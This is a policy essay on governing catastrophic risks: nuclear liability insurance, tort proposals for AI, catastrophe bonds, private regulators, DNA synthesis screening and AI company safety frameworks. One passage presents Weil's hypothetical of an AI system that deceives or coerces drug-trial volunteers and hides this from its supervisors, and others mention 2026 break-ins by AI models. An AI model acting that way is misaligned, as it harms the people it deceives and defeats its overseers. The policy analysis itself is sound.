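A legislature could instead require companies to have enough assets to pay for any harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) points out that such a rule excludes some owners who should be allowed to operate. If a chemical plant might do $2 million of damage but the expected damage is only $100,000, an owner willing to pay $100,000 should be able to run it, even without $2 million in assets. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, the rule would exclude nearly everyone and amount to a ban. Courts could also make parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' accidents, but this helps only if the parent is much richer than the subsidiary.

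### Sixty-nine years of nuclear insurance

American nuclear power is the longest-running test of liability for a possible catastrophe. In 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of federal cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. Congress meant the act to last ten years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065.

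The industry now provides nearly all of the cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each large nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total $15.5 billion, which a 5 per cent surcharge can raise to about $16.3 billion. Owners cannot be required to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

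The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The original federal guarantee has mostly lapsed. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that the industry's own cover passed the old limit of $560 million in November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence. The guarantee survives for reactors below 100 megawatts. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay for damage above that, up to $560 million.

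The scheme has a good record of paying claims, though no accident has yet exhausted even the first layer. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around Three Mile Island, insurers were already able to give them money for living expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the accident's claims and legal costs at about $71 million. A much larger accident could overwhelm the scheme. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident, also involving three reactors, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

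The pool works less well as an incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident at one reactor costs the public $10 billion. Insurance pays $500 million, and the pool covers the other $9.5 billion by charging $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner whose reactor failed pays the same share as an owner on the other side of the country. Owners therefore have a reason to want each other to be careful, but the pool doesn't give them the power to enforce it.

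The value of their own plants gives owners a stronger motive to prevent accidents than liability does. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times the public's claims. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which criticises the industry's subsidies, notes that operators can get far more cover for their own damage and lost business than for harm to other people. An AI company might have less of this motive, because a model could do enormous damage elsewhere and leave the company's computers intact.

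### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it reactor owners would have to buy more insurance or bear more risk. Supporters reply that the government has never had to pay for an accident above the limit. In a passage quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, the economist Geoffrey Rothwell concludes that there has been "no direct subsidy" through the act. The economist Anthony Heyes rejected this kind of argument in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), writing that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, the offer would be worth something to him whether or not he crashed. Heyes is right, but we can't tell from his example how large the subsidy is.

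In 1990 Rothwell and a colleague estimated that the US cap on liability for nuclear accidents was worth up to $33 million per reactor per year to operators, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and a co-author found an error in the estimate, and correcting it reduced the figure about tenfold. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated the subsidy at about $600,000, and calculated that even ten times as much would add only 1 per cent to the cost of nuclear electricity.

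The disagreement is mainly about how often severe accidents happen. If such an accident did $500 billion of damage beyond the cap, a subsidy of $33 million would imply one accident every 15,000 reactor-years, and a subsidy of $600,000 would imply one in more than 800,000. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents with damage in the hundreds of billions, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That record is hard to reconcile with the $600,000 figure unless American reactors are much safer than the rest. They may be, since no American power station uses Chernobyl's design and few face tsunamis.

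Heyes doesn't trust his own estimate either. He and Rothwell both worked backwards from what insurers charged, which assumes that insurers know the true risk, and Heyes thinks nobody does. This is a problem for every scheme that uses insurance premiums to measure a danger, and it's worse for new technologies, which don't have 20,000 years of operation to learn from.

### Paying for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that Price-Anderson is the wrong model for AI. In his view, it matters less if a reactor's owner doesn't bear the cost of the worst accidents, because regulators know how to make reactors safe. He wants AI developers to have every reason to work out how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, because nobody knows how.

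Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophes that didn't happen. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add this amount as punitive damages, giving each victim another $20 million. The company could perhaps pay this, but it could never pay the $1 trillion cost of an actual catastrophe.

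The calculation works only if a near miss is almost certain to come before a catastrophe and reach a court. If the company expects only a 10 per cent chance of that, its expected bill is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. A court could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but many companies would then be judgment-proof again.

Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if companies expected few warnings. He also sees a danger that they would learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that such warnings do occur. They also show how a warning can fail to lead to a lawsuit, because Anthropic discovered its first cases only by searching old records, and people can't sue over a break-in they haven't noticed.

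The 0.2 per cent is also hard to estimate. Weil replies that regulators have to make such estimates too, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. The experts and superforecasters in Clancy's analysis differed more than a hundredfold on the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens. A hundredfold disagreement here would be the difference between $2 billion and $20 million.

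Courts could make part of this change without new legislation. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests they could treat the training of unpredictable AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category to which American courts already apply strict liability. Awarding punitive damages for harm that didn't occur would be a much bigger step. Weil knows of no precedent for it, and punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow it, and a statute would warn companies in advance, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

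A statute might not be enough to allow the punitive award in Weil's example, which is 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds legislatures as well as courts.

Weil would also require AI companies to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A company could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead, which would give insurers something close to a veto. But neither insurance nor damages would address every way a developer can endanger people. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that one company's advance may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that a court couldn't reasonably hold the first company liable for their accidents.

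### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can also take on disaster risk directly by buying catastrophe bonds. They put money into a trust and receive interest above the usual rate. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The money is already in the trust, so the scheme doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

Bond investors can also reward care. If a precaution cuts the yearly chance of losing a $100 million bond from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected yearly loss falls from $1 million to $500,000, so investors should accept a lower interest rate. But they have to understand the precaution first, and insurers have the same problem.

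Most catastrophe bonds cover storms and earthquakes, which have long records and easily measured triggers. Pandemics have proved harder to cover. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. Payment depended on conditions such as the number of deaths, the number of countries affected and the time since the outbreak began. The bonds and a related scheme paid out about $196 million for Covid, but only in spring 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. A trigger for losing control of an AI system would be even harder to write.

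The market for catastrophe bonds is also small. Investors held a little over $50 billion of them in 2025, about a twentieth of the $1 trillion loss in the earlier example. These bonds require little from a legislature beyond ordinary contract law, but a company has no reason to issue one for harm to strangers unless it would be legally liable for that harm.

### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, propose using competition to improve regulation. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the required outcomes, perhaps with better software for testing models, would win customers.

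For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum number of injuries per million miles. It could compare the records of the cars that each private regulator oversaw, and revoke the licence of any regulator whose cars did badly. Officials could do this without understanding the cars' software as well as the companies do, but they would need a statute that compelled companies to buy regulation, and enough independence to revoke a popular regulator's licence.

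Without that threat, competition would favour the most lenient regulator. Sellers of mortgage bonds, for example, could choose which credit-rating agency to pay, and the agencies gave their highest rating to many bonds that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Hadfield and Clark intend private regulators to compete on cost and convenience, not on how well they meet the public goals, so the government has to check the outcomes.

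The government can't judge private regulators by their results when the catastrophes they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose it wants the yearly chance of disaster to stay below 0.1 per cent. A regulator that meets this target has about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, but a regulator whose companies are ten times as dangerous still has about a 90 per cent chance. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods instead, and would need much of the expertise it had hoped to do without. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, accepts that the approach won't work in all circumstances.

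California lawmakers considered something similar in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and its original version would have given developers who obtained a certificate some protection from lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. Protection from lawsuits would give companies a reason to take part, but it would also reduce the pressure liability puts on them, so the scheme would depend heavily on the quality of the certification.

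### Liability and insurance for AI in 2026

Companies can now buy insurance against some AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by errors such as a chatbot's false statements. The start-up AIUC tests AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for those that pass, much as the boiler company did.

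Other insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides other cover for those. No comparable pool covers the AI losses that insurers exclude.

Insurers worry particularly about many customers relying on the same model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use one model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere at once, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money in reserve.

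AI developers themselves seem to carry little insurance. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, though some people familiar with the policy said it was less. Even $300 million is 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion.

Courts have begun to apply existing law to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product liability claim over her son's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Cases like this may make companies more careful with individual users, but companies can learn little from them about what they would owe for an engineered epidemic.

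The European Union's new product liability rules expressly include software and apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. People hurt by a product must prove that it was defective, but not that its maker was negligent. However, the maker can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is true of many of the most worrying risks. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

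Weil's framework remains a proposal in the United States, and he was still arguing for it in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers who neglected safety and whose models then caused a catastrophe. SB 53, which California passed a year later, instead requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to carry insurance, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with the $50 million a year that the precaution in the earlier example would cost.

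## Voluntary control by scientists and companies

Colleagues and competitors sometimes make people careful when courts and customers don't. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource, such as a pasture, often preserve it without a government or a private owner taking charge. Many economists had expected herders to keep adding cows until they ruined the pasture, because each herder bears only a small part of the damage.

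### What made restraint work for herders and fishers

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 lets villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they can feed through the winter. The cows all go up the mountain on the same day. An official counts them, fines anyone who has sent too many, and keeps half of the fine.

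Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements shared several features. Members knew who belonged to the group and had a say in the rules. They could see whether others were obeying, and they punished a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. They also expected to deal with one another for years, and the government let them run their own affairs. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated through them. At Bodrum, trawlers, small boats and charter boats competed for the same fish, and their operators failed to agree on rules.

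Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also ran experiments in which students lost money if they overused a shared resource. Groups that couldn't talk earned about 21 per cent of the maximum possible. Groups that could talk between rounds earned about 73 per cent. Those that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90 per cent, after paying for the fines. When the experimenters imposed fines and allowed no discussion, groups did worse than with no fines.

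Some of Ostrom's conditions hold for dangerous technologies. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, and they expect to compete for years. But more than 700 companies sell synthetic DNA, and far more people know how to use it. Outsiders also can't easily see what goes on in a laboratory or data centre, and a company can't fine its competitors. A herder who helps to ruin the pasture loses his own grazing, whereas nearly all the victims of an engineered virus would be strangers to the company that sold the DNA.

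Ostrom later applied her ideas to climate change, arguing for polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies, from towns to international organisations, make and enforce rules for the same problem. People can then start without waiting for a world treaty. This approach suits climate change because partial efforts add up. If one city insulates its buildings, emissions fall whatever other cities do. It suits DNA sales less well, because a company that turns away a dangerous customer achieves little if the next company accepts the order.

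### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, other researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species.

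Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause.

Scientists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They agreed that a few experiments, including some with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, should not go ahead.

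The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the guidelines call for each research institution to have a biosafety committee to oversee recombinant DNA research. The NIH could enforce them because it funded much of American biology research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without the required approval and lost some of his federal grants.

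Private companies didn't depend on those grants, so for them the guidelines were voluntary. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone doing such research there to follow the guidelines. Congress considered several bills that would have done the same nationally, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

Biologists in 1974 were unusually well placed to restrain themselves. Few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists knew one another, published their results and relied on the same funders and journals. Laboratory staff would probably have been the first to fall ill. The scientists also gave up little, since the pause lasted only seven months.

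Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to a short pause and that a public funder can enforce the resulting rules. It is much weaker evidence that such rules can contain a serious hazard, because the dangers people feared never appeared and the NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years. The agreement also did not stop governments that wanted dangerous microbes. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

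### Why one careless member can be enough

Biology has since grown far beyond the group that met at Asilomar. Epstein and colleagues recount that in January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues published their method for building horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which experts had thought infeasible. Horsepox is not a regulated virus, but it belongs to the same genus as smallpox. Two journals had turned the paper down before a third accepted it. People still dispute whether publishing it was a mistake, but if it was, the caution of the first two journals did not prevent it.

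Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and all want to do what is best for the world. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With five laboratories, it would be about 23 per cent. The most optimistic laboratory in effect makes the decision, and it is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

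They propose that each member give weight to what the others think, for example by going ahead only if most of the group agrees. If the five laboratories voted and made their errors independently, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 23 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Voting helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake. Scientists in one field all benefit from its growth, so they may all underestimate its dangers. A rule of deferring to the majority can also hold back someone who is right when most colleagues are wrong. And the unilateralist's curse describes people with good intentions. A company that ignores a danger to make money, or a person who wants to cause harm, won't let others vote on the decision.

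### How DNA companies came to screen orders

In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. That summer, seven synthesis companies formed a consortium to keep dangerous DNA away from people who might misuse it and to lobby for what they considered sensible regulation. Epstein and colleagues report that the consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

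A company screens a DNA order by comparing the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. In 2009 a group of German companies was finishing a code of conduct that would have an expert look at every worrying match. Two of the largest manufacturers then announced a cheaper, fully automatic method that used a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within about two months.

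Peer pressure worked much as Ostrom would have hoped, in a small industry whose members cared about their reputations. In November 2009, both of those manufacturers joined three other companies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review after all. The US government issued voluntary guidance a year later, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies were complying with it.

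The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes. Coverage looks much worse when measured by the number of companies. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) cite data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, but many are in countries where officials have not yet asked them to screen.

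Consortium membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members and 24 of the 25 non-members. In this test, membership made almost no difference. Turning such material into a working virus still takes considerable skill, but screening is supposed to stop people before they reach that stage.

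Even if screening improved so much that each of the 38 companies independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous order, someone who tried them all would still have a 98 per cent chance of finding one that accepted. Companies could reduce this chance by warning one another about suspicious customers, but orders are commercially confidential. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that mistrust between the United States and China also makes such warnings harder to share.

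Competition also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. As DNA became cheaper, each order brought in less money to pay for an expert's time. A company that skips screening can charge less, deliver sooner and accept customers that others refuse. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem. They would start by getting more companies to do basic checks, since a demanding standard could discourage small providers altogether. Two free screening programs, SecureDNA and one from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, should make this easier.

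### American, British and European rules in 2026

The US government is using research money to enforce screening, as it did with recombinant DNA. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen all but the shortest orders with software that NIST, the standards agency, has tested. NIST will also send the suppliers test orders, so the government will no longer have to rely on their assurances.

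Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines will normally have to block any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, as happened when President Trump revoked the executive order behind his predecessor's screening framework and ordered a replacement, which arrived 15 months late. Two bills in Congress would go further. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that the Senate version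 would direct the commerce secretary to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers.

Britain still relies on voluntary guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). In July 2026, the UK government promised in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report to decide within 12 months whether to make the guidance legally binding. Ministers are considering amending existing laws, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

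The European Commission proposed a stricter system in December 2025. Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union would have to screen. Mehta and Hopkins report that violators could pay up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue, and they expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The proposal was still under discussion in October 2026, when OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reported that members of Austria's upper house broadly welcomed it, though one cited a warning from the country's provinces about giving the Commission more power.

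None of these places yet has a law in force that requires every DNA company to screen. But a law in one large market might be enough to change behaviour elsewhere. American customers buy about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to follow American rules to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, though someone seeking a careless supplier could still look in the other half.

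### AI companies' promises to themselves

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, far fewer than in the DNA industry. Since 2023, several have published safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do before training or releasing such a model.

Anthropic borrowed the structure of its framework from the safety levels of biological laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, describes two of the levels. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no more detailed than what an internet search provides. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If those measures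 weren't ready, it would have to weaken the model or delay the release.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the release even though the company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion and its competitors were preparing releases of their own. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

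The delay shows that a framework can give staff a recognised reason to stop a release. But it was short, and the company never had to choose between its rules and a valuable product. About a week before Anthropic applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered some threats from its own employees. In Törbel an official counts the cows, whereas an AI company writes its own limits, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the limits afterwards.

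Competition has weakened the promises too. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it said it would first check that the overall risk wouldn't rise much and would announce any change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original commitment to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but a promise that lapses when others are careless gives little protection when people need it most.

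Companies have still held models back since then. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The halt followed a summer of widely reported break-ins by AI models, so OpenAI also had its reputation to protect.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

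The AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. For example, if Anthropic would have developed a dangerous capability on 1 June and a competitor on 4 June, delaying Anthropic by six weeks would postpone the capability's arrival by only three days. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay.

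One company's restraint therefore probably does very little to delay the first dangerous model, but it could help in other ways. If Anthropic uses the time well, its own model may be safer, and other companies may find it harder to claim that no company can wait. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't mind, but this is weak evidence because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.

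A joint delay would do much more, and a group this small could probably negotiate one. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they might need a government's permission first. Each would also want proof that the others had stopped, and none can inspect a rival's data centres without its consent.

### When the members ask for a law

Many people in these industries have concluded that they need government to compel them. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies have agreed on how to behave and asked one another to comply, but that one provider's failure can undo everyone else's work. He wants Congress to require screening, with audits and penalties. In June 2026, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials made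 a similar request in an open letter, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In AI, Amodei's November essay also called for legislation, including mandatory testing.

One explanation is that they have tried regulating themselves and found the limits of doing so. A DNA consortium can expel a member, but it has no power over companies that never joined, which can take the orders that careful companies refuse. Ostrom's work suggests that such limits are likely in an industry with hundreds of members who can't see or punish one another's conduct.

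The less flattering explanation is that established companies want protection from competitors. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour mandatory screening, warn that large companies can comply more easily than small ones and so stand to gain from regulation. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said, though people who sincerely fear a danger can still prefer the remedy that suits their company.

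Both explanations can be true, and both were for the companies that formed the first DNA consortium in 2006. For DNA screening, the first seems to matter more. Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the influenza test shipped the order, so a law with real testing would force the established companies to improve too, and small companies can already get screening software free. The suspicion is harder to dismiss in AI, where thorough testing of a new model is expensive. Unless a law exempted smaller developers, its costs would be much harder for a start-up to bear than for Anthropic, which had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's essay.

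## What national governments can do that others cannot

Amodei and Gammack want a law because no company can make its competitors follow a safety rule. Compelling people who refuse is one of five powers that people often reserve for the state. The others are taxing people to pay for public goods, keeping secrets and gathering intelligence, controlling borders and scarce materials, and using force. Private groups can do a version of each, sometimes well.

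### Five powers and their private substitutes

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require shops to follow a common security standard for card data. They can enforce it without a new law because nearly every shop needs to take cards, and a shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to do so. A careless DNA supplier, however, can operate without joining the industry's consortium. A government can fine the supplier or close it down, provided the supplier is inside the country and someone checks on it.

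A government can pay for protection with taxes, for which donations are the nearest substitute. In the earlier example of a $10 million defence that would protect a million people, each person preferred the others to pay. A government can charge each of them $10 and build the defence. It can also spend on a scale that few donors could match. In 2020 the US government committed more than $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, partly to order Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Pfizer paid for its own research, but it had a government order worth $1.95 billion months before regulators authorised its vaccine. Governments don't always use this power. Congress funded only a small part of the pandemic plan that the White House proposed in 2021.

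Private companies can sometimes detect threats that governments miss, but they can't lawfully tap a suspect's telephone or search a stranger's laboratory, as a government can. In December 2020 the security company FireEye found that hackers had entered its network through software made by another company, SolarWinds. The same hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, had been inside several federal agencies for months without the government noticing. FireEye was examining its own network, which required no government powers.

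A national government can impose secrecy on people who never agreed to it, whereas a company's confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it. Bostrom notes that under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A 1951 law lets defence agencies order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. Such laws mostly delay the spread of a technology. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but Bostrom says that without those secrets the Soviet Union would still have built a bomb within another year or two.

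A company that makes something scarce can refuse to sell it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and it could choose to stop selling equipment to China. But according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, which is a lot to give up voluntarily. The company also can't search ships for equipment that a customer has resold.

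Private substitutes for government are weakest where force is needed. Microsoft has shut down many criminal hacking networks since 2010, but it usually gets a court order first, so it relies on the state's power. Governments can still use force too late. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with the nerve gas sarin in June 1994, and by the end of that year the police had found chemical traces of sarin production near its compound. But they were wary of raiding a religious organisation, and did not do so until March 1995, two days after the cult had released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

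Taxes, searches, customs checks and arrests depend on a right to compel people who never agreed to take part. No private body has a general right to do this. The right matters most when one person who refuses to cooperate can do great harm.

### Why nuclear material is the strongest case

Compulsion works best when a danger depends on something rare that officials can find and count, such as the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while a typical bomb needs uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Uranium-235 behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate it using a difference in weight of about 1 per cent, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges.

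The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what a first bomb requires. Extracting that much takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and about 5,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges would have to run for roughly a year. Making plutonium requires a reactor, then a heavily shielded plant to separate it from the used fuel. More than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the sites that made these materials, and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

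Keeping the design of a nuclear bomb secret is a much weaker form of control. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secret information to design a bomb. They produced a credible design in less than three years.

Governments therefore control the material. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold it, and the strictest rules apply from 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form or 2 kg of plutonium. The licence holder must check its employees' backgrounds, keep armed guards and defend the site in mock attacks. It must also keep accounts of the material. Staff add what arrived to what was there before, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure on site. International inspectors use similar accounts to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons.

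Regulators want guards, seals and cameras as well as accounting, because no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two checks and measures it to within 1 per cent, 8 kg could disappear without anyone being sure, and the IAEA treats that amount as enough for a bomb. In the mid-1960s, American officials found that a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for about 100 kg of highly enriched uranium. Some of it had ended up in waste, pipes and floors, but investigators never fully explained the loss.

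President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them now, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Aum Shinrikyo was wealthy and bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it looked for uranium, but it came nowhere near building a bomb.

State control has a better record with nuclear weapons than with any other technology that could kill millions. Much of that success is due to physics, since the same guards and licences would have achieved little if a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Controls have also restrained private groups much better than governments, because a government that uses licensing to stop citizens from keeping plutonium can still build a bomb itself.

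### Germs, software and chips

Pathogens are hard to control because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour can produce about a million descendants in ten hours, so a thief needs only a trace, and an inventory in grams is little use for detecting theft. Many dangerous microbes also live in nature, and people can make some viruses from synthetic DNA.

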